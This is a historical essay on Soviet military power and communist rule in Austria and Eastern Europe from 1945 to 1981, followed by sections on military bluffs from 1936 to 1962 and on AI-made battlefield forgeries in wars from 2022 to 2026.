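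Franz Olah, the leader of the building workers' union, broke up what remained of the strike. He armed his men with wooden clubs and knuckledusters, and they drove strikers off the streets on 4 and 5 October. The Alfred Klahr Gesellschaft, a historical society close to the Communist Party, puts the number of Olah's men at about 2,000. Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Austrian general strike* says that Olah was in close contact with the Americans. American and British troops stayed on alert but never went into action.

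The government told Austrians that it had defeated a putsch. Lewis found from the cabinet's minutes that ministers never discussed a putsch at their three meetings during the strikes. Helmer told his colleagues that the Russians had no serious aims, because otherwise they would also have taken the railway stations and government offices. The foreign minister, Karl Gruber, said Austria could not have stopped them if they had wanted to use force. Lewis concludes that ministers used the word "putsch" to discredit a strike over unpopular prices. Mueller gives more weight to official fears of Soviet intervention, and some ministers may well have worried more than the minutes record. American sources reported that the chancellor, Leopold Figl, asked for American help on the first day of the strikes in Vienna.

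Gruber's remark also limits how much credit Olah can be given. Olah's men could beat communist strikers, but only because Soviet soldiers stayed in their barracks. The communists in Prague had also won without Soviet soldiers, but they had the police and a militia. In Vienna, the communists' opponents ran the interior ministry and had the support of Olah's builders.

### Why no communist state followed

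The presence of Western troops is the most obvious explanation for why the Soviets did not take over all of Austria, although those troops were too weak to defeat the Red Army. William Stearman, an American political officer in Austria in the early 1950s, recalled in an interview published by the American oral history group ADST that by 1947 the West did not have one combat-ready infantry division in Western Europe. But to take over the whole country, the Soviets would have had to confront three other powers and risk a much larger war.

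This does not explain why eastern Austria remained part of a democratic state. Western troops held western Germany too, and the Soviet zone there became a communist state in 1949. One difference is that Germany had no national government after its surrender, while all four powers recognised Austria's. A communist state in eastern Austria would have had to break away from a government that Stalin had helped to create. Partition would therefore have been more awkward for Moscow, but still possible.

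The weakness of the Austrian communist party explains less of why there was no takeover. Hungary's communists also lost a free election in 1945, but Soviet pressure got them the interior ministry, while in Austria the Soviets let a Socialist hold that post.

Moscow's limited aims explain this contrast better, but inferring them only from Soviet restraint would be circular. Mueller cites other evidence. Moscow did not invite the Austrian Communists to join the Cominform, and Stalin seems never to have received their leaders. Soviet drafts on the division of post-war Europe also put Austria in a neutral zone with Germany, Italy and Switzerland. But Moscow later accepted Germany's partition, so these early plans did not determine its later policy. Moscow also kept funding the Austrian Communists. Mueller concludes that Stalin did want a communist Austria, but not enough to risk the country's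 partition or a clash with the West.

With its occupation forces, Moscow could thus have set up a communist state in the east, but it did not want one. It could not have taken the whole country without a confrontation.

### The State Treaty of 1955

Stalin was slow to agree to a treaty, partly because his troops in Austria gave him a legal reason to keep others in Hungary and Romania. After he died in 1953, his successors relaxed the occupation, and early in 1955 Nikita Khrushchev, by then the dominant leader, decided to end it. The four powers and Austria signed the State Treaty on 15 May. It came into force on 27 July, when France deposited its ratification in Moscow, and the occupying troops had until 25 October to leave (Demokratiezentrum Wien, 2022). On 26 October the Austrian parliament declared permanent neutrality, which had been Moscow's condition for the treaty.

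In return for leaving, Moscow ensured that Austria would not join NATO. Together with Switzerland, Austria now separated NATO's forces in Germany from those in Italy. Khrushchev could also present the withdrawal as proof of his policy of "peaceful coexistence", and it helped bring President Eisenhower to a summit in Geneva that July. He gave up little economically, since most of the Soviet-run factories were heavily in debt or close to bankruptcy. The legal argument for keeping troops in Hungary and Romania no longer mattered much, because the Soviet Union had signed the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance with its Eastern European allies, the day before the State Treaty.

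Molotov approved of having left Finland alone, but according to Eurozine he still regretted the withdrawal from Austria shortly before he died in 1986.

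## Soviet troops and communist rule in Eastern Europe, 1953–1981

After the Soviet army left Austria in 1955, it kept garrisons in East Germany, Poland and Hungary. The communist parties there already held power and ran the police, the courts, the schools and nearly every newspaper, which gave them means of persuasion that the French and Italian parties never had. Five crises between 1953 and 1981 tested whether parties with this much control could survive unrest without a foreign army.

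### East Germany in June 1953

On 16 June 1953 building workers in East Berlin stopped work over an order to produce 10 per cent more for the same pay. The next day strikes and demonstrations broke out in about 700 towns and villages. Up to a million of East Germany's 18 million people took part over several days. Crowds demanded free elections and stormed prisons and party offices.

The East German police could not stop them. Officers had little training in crowd control, their orders were confused, and some gave up their weapons. The party's leaders sheltered at the Soviet headquarters in Karlshorst, on the edge of Berlin. At 1 p.m. the Soviet commandant declared a state of emergency, and Soviet tanks cleared the streets. The Cold War International History Project's *Leadership Transition in a Fractured Bloc* (1998) notes that Soviet forces crushed the rising in a day and did not need to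 invade because they were already in the country. Historians have identified at least 55 dead.

Stalin's successors already doubted that the Eastern European parties were governing well. That month they summoned Hungary's leader, Mátyás Rákosi, to Moscow and told him he had driven his country to "the brink of a catastrophe". They had also pressed the East German leaders to ease their policies, but those leaders had kept the higher work quotas.

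The police might have regained control without the tanks, since the crowds had few weapons and no plan for governing. The party did not want to rely on that, and later that year it began arming militias of trusted factory workers.

### Hungary in October and November 1956

Rákosi's party had ruled Hungary without rivals since 1948. On 23 October 1956 a student march in Budapest grew into a huge demonstration, and by that night people were fighting the secret police for the radio building. The party leader, Ernő Gerő, asked for Soviet troops, who entered the city before dawn. This first intervention made matters worse. The tanks had little infantry to protect them, and young people attacked them with petrol bombs. Most Hungarian soldiers stayed out of the fighting, and some joined the rebels.

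Party rule dissolved within a week. Workers' councils took over factories, and revolutionary committees took over towns. Imre Nagy, a reformist communist who had become prime minister on 24 October, abolished the secret police and then announced the end of the one-party state. The party had almost 900,000 members at the start of the year, while its successor had fewer than 40,000 in early December.

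The historian Mark Kramer has studied notes of the Soviet leadership's meetings that autumn, taken by the official Vladimir Malin. In the Cold War International History Project's *New Evidence on 1953, 1956 Crises*, he writes that Soviet leaders at first may have hoped Nagy would restore order while keeping Hungary loyal. They wavered between withdrawing their troops and sending more. On 30 October Palmiro Togliatti, still leader of the Italian communists, wrote to Moscow that the Hungarian government was moving "irreversibly in a reactionary direction". The next day the Soviet leaders replied that they agreed, and they also decided to invade. Nagy did not announce that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact until 1 November, so his announcement cannot have caused the decision, though the Soviet leaders may have seen it coming.

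About 60,000 Soviet soldiers began the second intervention before dawn on 4 November. János Kádár, a minister in Nagy's government, had disappeared from Budapest three days earlier. Soviet officials had flown him to Moscow, where they chose him to head a new government. A radio station in Soviet Ukraine announced the new government as the attack began, and Kádár reached Budapest on 7 November with a Soviet escort. Moscow had prepared Kuusinen's government for Finland similarly. Kádár can hardly have had more support than Kuusinen, but this time the Soviet army took the capital.

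Nagy took refuge in the Yugoslav embassy. Soviet and Hungarian officials persuaded him to come out on 22 November by promising he would be safe, according to notes published by World History Commons. Soviet security troops arrested him as soon as he left the building and took him to Romania. The Hungarian authorities hanged him in June 1958.

About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died in the fighting, and some 200,000 people fled abroad. Workers kept striking into the winter, and Kádár's government executed more than 200 people. In the 1960s he released most political prisoners, and living standards rose. Many Hungarians came to accept his rule, but by then they had learned that Moscow would fight to keep him in power.

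### Why the Soviet army halted outside Warsaw

Poland's crisis began four months before Hungary's. On 28 June 1956 workers in Poznań marched over pay and conditions, and the protest turned violent. Polish troops and security forces put it down in two days, leaving 53 people dead and hundreds wounded. Some Polish officers objected to opening fire, but Soviet commanders and their Polish allies still dominated the army.

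By October the party was about to choose Władysław Gomułka, whom it had purged under Stalin, as its leader. He wanted Soviet officers out of the Polish army, above all Marshal Konstantin Rokossowski, a Polish-born Soviet commander whom Stalin had installed as Poland's defence minister.

On 19 October Nikita Khrushchev flew to Warsaw uninvited with other Soviet leaders and a dozen senior officers. He had also ordered Soviet units in northern and western Poland to advance slowly on the capital. The talks lasted from about 11 a.m. until 3 a.m. the next day, according to *Aleksander Zawadzki's Notes from the 19-20 October Polish-Soviet Talks* (1956). When an aide told Gomułka during the talks that tanks were approaching, Gomułka asked Khrushchev to stop them, and after some hesitation Khrushchev did.

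Rokossowski could keep the regular army from preparing to defend Gomułka, but he had no authority over the Internal Security Corps, which was under the interior ministry. The Corps took up positions around Warsaw and called for reinforcements. The party had built it to fight domestic enemies, and its men were now ready to fight the Soviet army and perhaps Polish regulars.

Gomułka became party leader on 20 October, and Rokossowski lost his seat on the party's Politburo. Khrushchev was furious. In Moscow the Soviet leaders discussed more manoeuvres and a "provisional revolutionary committee" to replace Gomułka, but on 21 October they agreed to refrain from military action for the time being. Three days later Khrushchev said that it would be easy to find a reason for a conflict with Poland but very hard to end one.

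The two sides settled on a bargain over the following weeks.

| Gomułka's side | Khrushchev's side |
|---|---|
| Poland stayed in the Warsaw Pact | Gomułka kept the leadership |
| Soviet troops stayed in Poland | Rokossowski went back to Moscow in November |
| Gomułka stopped officers who were planning for a full Soviet withdrawal | Poland got more freedom to choose its own domestic policies |
| He told half a million people at a Warsaw rally to go back to work | Moscow dropped the idea of replacing him |

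Historians give different reasons why the Soviet Union did not attack Poland. Kramer stresses the risk of Polish resistance and Gomułka's promises to stay in the alliance. He adds that Soviet leaders seem to have feared that Gomułka would arm the workers, though there is little sign that he did. Persak thinks China's firm objection and the rising in Hungary made an attack impossible. Kramer's explanation fits the first decision better, because Soviet leaders made it two days before the fighting in Budapest. But they had only postponed action, and the Hungarian rising gave them a strong reason not to act later. Kramer himself believes that without it they might have refused to give up Rokossowski.

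Gomułka was also more popular than any Polish communist before him, largely because people thought he was standing up to Moscow.

### Czechoslovakia in 1968

Czechoslovakia had no Soviet garrison after 1945, and its communists had governed for twenty years when their new leader, Alexander Dubček, abolished censorship in 1968 and promised a more open socialism. His party kept control of the streets, unlike Hungary's, and did not ask to leave the Warsaw Pact. But Soviet leaders feared that it would lose control later and that other countries would follow its example.

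On the night of 20 August 1968, about 200,000 soldiers from the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria invaded Czechoslovakia, and more followed. The Czechoslovak army obeyed orders to stay in its barracks. By the end of the year the invasion had killed about 100 to 140 Czechs and Slovaks, some in road accidents with military vehicles.

The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia went smoothly militarily, but its political plan failed immediately. A few conservative leaders had secretly asked Moscow for help and were supposed to win a majority in the party's ruling body, which would then welcome the troops. Instead it voted seven to four to condemn the invasion. The conservatives then tried to form a government under Alois Indra, but President Ludvík Svoboda refused to appoint it. Secret radio stations kept broadcasting, people took down street signs to confuse the soldiers, and a party congress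 met undetected in a factory in occupied Prague. In a preface that Byrne reprints in *New Evidence on the Polish Crisis 1980-1982*, the playwright and later president Václav Havel recalled that society "began to unite quite unexpectedly" within hours.

Soviet troops had arrested Dubček and flown him out of the country. The Soviet leaders had nobody in Prague to govern for them, so they had to negotiate with their prisoners. Svoboda flew to Moscow on 23 August and insisted that Dubček join the talks. On 26 August the Czechoslovak leaders signed a secret protocol, agreeing to restore control of the press, annul the factory congress and remove officials the Soviets disliked. Only František Kriegel refused to sign. Dubček went home as party leader and had to undo his own reforms.

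In October 1968 the Czechoslovak parliament approved a treaty that let Soviet troops stay. In March 1969 crowds celebrating an ice hockey victory over the Soviet team attacked Soviet offices and barracks, and Moscow used the riots to demand a new leader. Gustáv Husák replaced Dubček on 17 April, almost eight months after the invasion. When people demonstrated on the first anniversary of the invasion, Czechoslovak police, soldiers and militia broke up the crowds without Soviet help, killing several people. The party then questioned its members about their views, and nearly half a million were expelled or resigned.

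In August 1968 Czechs and Slovaks came close to the mass refusal to cooperate that Keyes favours. Their refusal stopped Indra from forming a government and kept Dubček in office for a while, but it didn't remove the Soviet troops, who could wait until the Czechoslovak leaders grew tired and divided.

### The Brezhnev Doctrine

Moscow justified the invasion with a rule that Western writers named after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, set it out in September 1968, and Brezhnev repeated it to a Polish party congress in November. He said that when hostile forces tried to turn a socialist country back towards capitalism, it became a problem for all socialist countries. Although Moscow had just invaded, he described military help as an extraordinary measure.

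Under the doctrine, Eastern European countries could not leave the Soviet bloc, whatever their own parties decided. The doctrine also made local police more effective, because people who defied them had to expect to face the Soviet army as well. The Polish government could therefore benefit from Soviet troops even while they stayed in their barracks.

### Soviet pressure on Poland in 1980–1981

In August 1980 strikers in Gdańsk won the right to form an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about ten million members. The Polish communist party could not keep its own members from joining, and about 20 per cent of the delegates at its July 1981 congress belonged to Solidarity.

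Moscow wanted Poland's leaders to crush the Solidarity union. Under a 1980 plan, up to 15 Soviet divisions would have entered Poland under cover of an exercise and joined Polish forces in a crackdown. In December of that year, Ryszard Kukliński, an officer on the Polish general staff who spied for the CIA, reported that 18 Soviet, Czechoslovak and East German divisions would come. Stanisław Kania, then Poland's party leader, later said he was shown a map with an invasion route while in Moscow that month, according to The Moscow Times' *Principals Rehash Polish Cold War*.

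The Soviet Union did not invade, but the exercises continued. In January 1981 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, told the Politburo of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU) that pressure would work only if the Poles could see that Soviet forces were ready. In April Brezhnev told his colleagues to keep up the pressure, but not so much that the Polish leaders gave up. Kania proved good at delay. *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981) records Brezhnev's complaint on 2 April that the Poles agreed with Soviet advice "but in practice do nothing". In October General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the prime minister and defence minister, replaced Kania as party leader.

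By then the Soviet leaders had become very reluctant to invade, although the Poles could not know this. On 29 October the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, said that Soviet troops would not go to Poland, and Ustinov agreed that it would be impossible to send them.

The Politburo discussed sending troops again on 10 December, three days before martial law. The notes of that meeting, also titled *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981), record Andropov accepting that Solidarity might win. "We can't risk such a step," he said. He expected Western economic sanctions and thought the Soviet Union had to look after itself first. Mikhail Suslov, who led the Politburo's commission on Poland, said an invasion would be a catastrophe and ruin Soviet efforts to appear peaceful. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, wanted the ambassador to tell Jaruzelski plainly that no troops would come. The Soviet Union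 was also already fighting a war in Afghanistan.

But the Soviet leaders did not promise to stay out of Poland in all circumstances. Andropov said they would have to protect the supply routes across Poland to the Soviet army in East Germany, and Ustinov was strengthening the Soviet garrisons in Poland. The Politburo might have changed its mind if fighting had broken out around those garrisons.

On the night of 12 December 1981, Polish soldiers and police occupied the streets with hundreds of tanks and armoured vehicles, cut the telephone lines and arrested thousands of Solidarity members. A writer for the Institute of National Remembrance, which keeps Poland's communist-era police files, argues that Jaruzelski succeeded in getting people to call this attack "martial law". Most resistance ended within two weeks. The deadliest incident was at the Wujek coal mine, where police shot nine miners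 dead. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* puts the total death toll at more than 100, which is higher than some other counts.

Soviet soldiers took no part in imposing martial law in Poland. Polish forces gave Moscow the result it wanted, although it disliked how they had pushed the Polish communist party aside, as *The USSR's Stance on the Introduction of Martial Law in Poland* (2023) notes.

### Did Jaruzelski prevent an invasion or ask for help?

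Jaruzelski maintained from the early 1990s that martial law had been the lesser of two evils, because the Soviet army would otherwise have come in. Kramer argues in Byrne's collection that by December 1981 Jaruzelski was asking for Soviet military help and was dismayed when Moscow refused.

Several former officials support Kramer. Anatoli Gribkov, the Warsaw Pact's chief of staff, wrote in 1992 that Jaruzelski had repeatedly asked for a guarantee of military help. Mikhail Gorbachev, who sat on the Politburo in 1981, recalled that a Polish leader had urgently called Suslov, who refused. Jaruzelski's friend Czesław Kiszczak, the interior minister, said that Jaruzelski telephoned Moscow on 12 December to ask about "help from the allies". Gorbachev and Kiszczak are the best witnesses because both admired Jaruzelski.

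Kramer relies most on a notebook that Viktor Anoshkin kept as adjutant to Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact's commander. The National Security Archive (1981) has a translation of the pages for 11 and 12 December. Anoshkin noted that Jaruzelski and a colleague had asked, through the Soviet ambassador, whether Poland could count on military assistance. The answer was "No troops will be sent." That day Jaruzelski's deputy, General Florian Siwicki, told Kulikov that Poland could not go ahead without Soviet support and might delay the operation by a day. Kulikov replied that the Poles had enough forces and that it was time to act.

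Jaruzelski answered Kramer in April 1998, and some of his objections hold up.

- Kramer attributed to Jaruzelski the exclamation "This is terrible news for us!!", and thought it more revealing than all the other documents. Anoshkin did not name the speaker. He wrote just below it, "What is Jaruzelski's situation now?!", which suggests that someone else was talking.
- Kramer quoted Andropov as saying that Jaruzelski had made martial law depend on military assistance. The full notes show that Andropov said this about economic assistance. He then added that Jaruzelski was raising military help too, "albeit indirectly".
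- Gribkov was on holiday that week, and parts of his article match Anoshkin's notebook almost word for word. Kramer took the match as confirmation, but Gribkov may simply have used the notebook or the same reports.
- An interior ministry paper of 25 November said that Warsaw Pact help was "not ruled out" if resistance became violent. Jaruzelski pointed out that it was an unsigned draft and that a later version of 5 December, with Kiszczak's handwritten comments, did not mention such help.

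His other arguments are weaker. He asked why he would have gone ahead after Moscow refused if he had thought he could not succeed alone. But he could have asked for backup, been refused and still decided that waiting would be worse. He also said that Siwicki denied offering a delay, since the plan depended on starting at a weekend. But Anoshkin wrote down the proposed change from Sunday to Monday, with the dates.

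Another document, apparently a record of Jaruzelski's talk with Kulikov on the night of 8 December, appeared years later. Jaruzelski told Vlasenko in an interview for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that he did not call it a forgery. As he remembered the text, Kulikov asked whether he could tell Brezhnev that the decision was made, and Jaruzelski replied, "Only if you provide us with help." Jaruzelski insisted that he had only described how dangerous the situation was and had never asked for troops.

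Suslov had a different explanation. He told the Politburo on 10 December that Jaruzelski was being sly, making requests Moscow could not meet so that he could blame Moscow later. If Suslov was right, the requests are weak evidence of what Jaruzelski wanted.

There is strong evidence that the Polish leadership asked whether Soviet troops would back it up if martial law failed. The evidence that Jaruzelski wanted them in the country is weaker, and it does not show that he had never feared an invasion. He may well have feared one in 1980, when the plans were serious, and been more afraid of failing alone a year later. Even after Suslov's answer he had some reason for doubt, because, as he pointed out, the Soviet leaders had kissed their Czechoslovak colleagues in Bratislava less than three weeks before invading in 1968. Zbigniew Brzezinski, formerly President Carter's national security adviser,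 said after seeing the documents that Jaruzelski could have told Moscow that Poland was his own business. But Jaruzelski did not have those documents in 1981, so the Soviet threat could still influence him even if nobody in Moscow meant to carry it out.

### What decades of propaganda had achieved

| Crisis | What local forces did | What Soviet forces did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1953 | Police lost control | Put down the rising | At least 55 |
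| Hungary, 1956 | Secret police fought; most soldiers stood aside | Intervened twice | About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers |
| Poland, 1956 | Put down Poznań in June; some prepared to fight the Soviets in October | Advanced on Warsaw and stopped | 53 in Poznań |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Army stayed in barracks | Occupied the country with their allies | About 100 to 140 |
| Poland, 1981 | Carried out martial law | Held exercises but stayed out | Possibly more than 100 |

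Years of control over schools and newspapers did not give the communist parties enough willing defenders. After eight years of ruling alone, the Hungarian party fell apart in a week. In December 1981 Jaruzelski told a Soviet visitor that the Polish party "in essence" no longer existed. According to Konstantin Rusakov, the Soviet official responsible for relations with the bloc, Jaruzelski planned to leave the party out of his speech announcing martial law and appeal to national feeling instead. He evidently thought that, even after 36 years of communist propaganda, Poles were more likely to obey him as a general than as a communist.

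Still, the communist parties did not always need a foreign army in the country to stay in power. Soviet troops left Romania in 1958, and its communists ruled for another three decades with their own police. Polish forces suppressed the opposition on their own in 1981, as Czechoslovak forces had in August 1969. But Soviet troops were stationed in both countries, and people remembered the Soviet interventions in Budapest and Prague. It is hard to tell how long people would have obeyed the local police without that memory.

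Propaganda may also have worked better than the crises suggest, since control held in most years. People may have obeyed in those years out of belief, habit or fear, which are hard to tell apart from outside. Some socialist ideas had certainly taken hold. Hungary's workers' councils wanted to run the factories, not return them to their old owners, and in a Czechoslovak poll of July 1968 most people preferred socialism to capitalism. But they wanted socialism without Moscow's control, so even where propaganda had succeeded, it had not made them loyal to the Soviet Union.

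In 1989, when Moscow would no longer intervene, communist governments fell across the region within months. The five states that had invaded Czechoslovakia also repudiated the Brezhnev Doctrine that year.

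## Bluffs and faked military strength

If Jaruzelski still feared an invasion in December 1981, after a year of Soviet exercises around Poland, then that fear had some of the effect of a real threat, even though the Politburo had already ruled an invasion out. In the earlier illustration, a government decides based on its own estimates of t, the chance that refusal brings an attack, and p, its chance of holding out. A bluff makes those estimates wrong. It costs much less than an army, but the target has to keep believing it until it has decided.

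### The march into the Rhineland

The Treaty of Versailles barred German troops from the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France and the Low Countries. On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent in about 30,000 soldiers, according to *Wehrmacht Units Occupy the Demilitarized Rhineland Zone* (German History in Documents and Images). Only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine, according to *Remilitarization of the Rhineland* in the same collection. French intelligence also counted police, labour-service men and Nazi party formations, and put the total at nearly 300,000. France massed troops on its border but did not advance.

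Many accounts treat the German march into the Rhineland as a pure bluff. History Today's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* describes a plan for some 19 battalions, which were to withdraw if the French acted. Hitler later said that his forces could hardly have resisted. Fire Direction Center (2013), a military blog, argues instead that the German army had much more support behind the leading troops and planned to fight. Both may be right if the battalions west of the Rhine were meant to fall back and the rest were meant to defend the river.

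France was in a poor position to test the bluff. Fire Direction Center points out that the French army had 340,000 men on paper but no substantial force ready to advance. Its generals wanted to mobilise first, and the government did not want to act without Britain. The inflated count of German troops gave ministers a reason not to act, which they already preferred, so it is hard to say how much the bluff achieved.

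The Rhineland already belonged to Germany, so the march was not a takeover. But it gave Hitler time to fortify the border and enlarge his army, and by 1938 he had much more military force to back his threats.

### General Vuillemin's visit to Berlin

In the summer of 1938 Germany was threatening Czechoslovakia, an ally of France. Germany publicised its army manoeuvres and the reservists taking part (Phillips, 2018, *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet*). On 16 August General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, landed in Berlin (*General Vuillemin arrived in Berlin*, 1938, caption in the Dutch archive collection Oorlogsbronnen).

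Göring showed Vuillemin dive-bombing, which the French had rejected as impractical, according to HistClo's *Munich Crisis*. According to the blog Chris Intel Corner (2012), a new German fighter also shot past Vuillemin's transport aircraft at great speed. In the usual version of the story, his hosts then discussed mass-producing the fighter, a Heinkel He 100, in front of him. Germany built only about two dozen He 100s and never equipped a front-line squadron with them.

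Vuillemin reported to Paris that his air force would barely survive a week of war with Germany. He repeated the warning in a letter to the prime minister, Édouard Daladier, who took the letter to the Munich conference, according to MILAVIA's *French Air Force before WW2*.

The display probably strengthened Vuillemin's pessimism more than it created it. He had told a French defence committee in March that Germany would wipe out his air force within a fortnight, and he was right that most of his aircraft were obsolete. But some estimates of German strength were far too high. That September, the American aviator Charles Lindbergh, who had toured German factories, told the French air minister that Germany had about 8,000 aircraft, when it had about 3,000 and little more than half of them were fit to fly.

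Daladier had other reasons to settle at Munich. Britain did not want to fight, and the French generals had no plan for a quick attack on Germany. A more accurate report from Vuillemin might have made him bargain harder, but France would still have lacked a modern air force.

### Khrushchev's missiles

In November 1956, as British and French troops were fighting in Egypt for control of the Suez Canal, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to both governments and asked what position they would be in if a stronger state attacked them with rockets. They accepted a ceasefire the next day. American pressure was probably the main reason, because the pound was falling and the United States would not support it until Britain stopped fighting. The Soviet Union probably had no rocket in service that could reach London from its own territory, but Khrushchev came to believe that the threat had worked.

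Khrushchev went further in August 1957, announcing after a successful test that the Soviet Union had intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that could reach "any part of the globe", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. That October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made the claim easy to believe. In November 1958 Moscow said it was producing the missiles in series. The same month he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin.

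American intelligence could see too little of the Soviet Union to check its missile strength. An internal CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead, to a 1957 estimate that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority". Belief in the gap also benefited the Air Force, which wanted money for missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign.

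The first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, writes that definitive proof came only from a mission in late 1961, which showed that no ICBMs were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defence, recalled in an interview kept by the broadcaster WGBH that officials had already concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told reporters so, which embarrassed the White House.

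| | What the other side believed | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| German troops in the Rhineland, 1936 | Nearly 300,000, including police and party formations | About 30,000 regular soldiers |
| German aircraft, 1938 | 8,000, by Lindbergh's estimate | About 3,000 |
| Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | 140 to 200 ready to launch, by an American forecast of 1960 | Four operational launch pads, plus a few test pads |

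On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric announced American superiority in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia. He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard. He later said that the speech concerned both Berlin and discussions with the NATO allies (American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986)). According to Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied that the threat did not frighten his country and boasted of warheads of up to 100 megatons.

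By then the missile bluff had lasted four years and won Khrushchev very little. It got him attention and may have helped him get an invitation to the United States in 1959, but Western troops were still in Berlin. Khrushchev had let his first deadline pass and set another in June 1961. He dropped that one on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech cannot have caused his retreat. The Berlin Wall, which went up in August 1961, stopped East Germans from leaving through the city, but Soviet divisions around Berlin protected its builders. The boasts also helped to justify an American missile programme that soon far outgrew the Soviet one.

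### When a bluff can work

The differences between these episodes suggest what a bluff needs.

- Some real force nearby. The French overcounted the Germans in the Rhineland, but there were thousands of soldiers to see. Khrushchev really had tested a missile, and his divisions stood around Berlin. An exaggeration is easier to believe than an invention.
- A target that cannot check. Vuillemin saw only the airfields and aircraft his hosts chose. American analysts waited four years for photographs of the whole Soviet Union.
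- A short deadline. Vuillemin's impressions had to last only six weeks, from his visit until Munich. Khrushchev's deadlines were months away and he kept postponing them, which gave the Americans time to launch a satellite.
- A target already inclined to believe. The French government did not want to march in 1936, and Vuillemin expected defeat before he saw Berlin.

These bluffs are well known, so they may not be typical. Historians can mistake a bluff that nobody exposed for a real threat, and a bluff that failed immediately may have left no record.

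The conditions also differ in importance. Khrushchev's missile claims fooled many Americans for years, but the United States refused to leave Berlin because it could have retaliated with terrible damage even if the claims had been true. As in the illustration, convincing a target that an attack is certain will not make it yield if it would rather fight.

### What exposure does to the next threat

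A government that has caught a neighbour bluffing should believe it less the next time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neighbour is as likely as not to be ready for war. If it is ready, it always threatens and attacks anyone who refuses. If it is not, it bluffs one time in five and never attacks. The chance that a threat is real is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83.

A government with a 20 per cent chance of holding out yields once t passes 0.6, so it gives in. If it later catches the neighbour bluffing, it may decide that an unready neighbour bluffs four times in five. The chance that the next threat is real then falls to

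0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56,

and the government refuses, although its own army is no stronger.

A state whose bluff has been exposed can regain credibility by producing the force it had claimed. At a meeting in February 1962, Khrushchev learned that he would have to wait years for a sizeable force of reliable ICBMs. Weapons and Warfare traces his decision to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba to that meeting. American aircraft photographed the missiles there in October. Exposure had made his boasts useless, but it also gave him a reason to deploy real missiles, which was much more dangerous.

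### The fake surrender of March 2022

Hitler needed real aircraft to impress Vuillemin. A forger can now make pictures of aircraft, soldiers or a surrender with none of them present.

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 that appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not fit the body and the voice was too deep. The Ukrainian government had warned of such a forgery two weeks earlier, and Zelensky denied it the same day in a video of his own. There is no sign that any unit surrendered. The Spanish news agency EFE has since reported that forgeries are far more convincing than in the first months of the invasion (Dagens' *How AI became a weapon in Ukraine's information war*).

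The fake video of Zelensky might have failed even with better images, because soldiers could check with their commanders, Zelensky was appearing in public almost daily, and the Ukrainian army was holding Kyiv. A similar video could do more harm in the first hours of an invasion, if the phones were down and the president was out of sight. Quisling's broadcast of April 1940, in which he spoke as himself, had some effect of this kind.

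### Battlefield forgeries in 2025 and 2026

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On 8 May a deepfake, a video altered by AI, showed the Pakistani military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It added invented words to footage of a real news conference, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) reports that users on X shared it nearly 700,000 times, although that number may refer to views. Someone identified it as a fake the same day, but several Indian outlets had already reported the admission as news. Some of them later removed their reports, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*.

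Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, cited a forged newspaper page from the same conflict when he told the Senate that The Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* found that the paper had printed no such article and that the page appeared to be AI-made. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* says the page may have been AI-made. Dar used it to boast, and nothing suggests that it affected a military decision.

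Fake images from the wars with Iran showed victories that Iran had not won. During the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iranian state media shared an AI-made picture of a downed F-35. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the state-controlled Tehran Times posted an AI-made picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar (Tuquero, 2026). The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-made posts about the 2026 war in two weeks, with millions of views (Kanchwala, 2026, *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict*).

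President Trump saw footage of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire and asked a general, who told him nothing had hit the ship (Yeni Şafak, *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier*, 2026). Trump blamed AI, but one widely shared clip of the burning carrier seems to have come from a video game and had been online since June 2025 (Duke, *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, 2026). It is unclear which clip Trump saw. Either way, the general could quickly correct the false impression because he knew where the ship was.

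In November 2025, dozens of AI-made videos showed Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering near Pokrovsk, a town Russia was trying to capture. One account gained several million views before TikTok deleted it, according to AFP's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*. From June 2026, Russian units and military bloggers took real footage of villages Russian forces did not hold and added soldiers raising a Russian flag.

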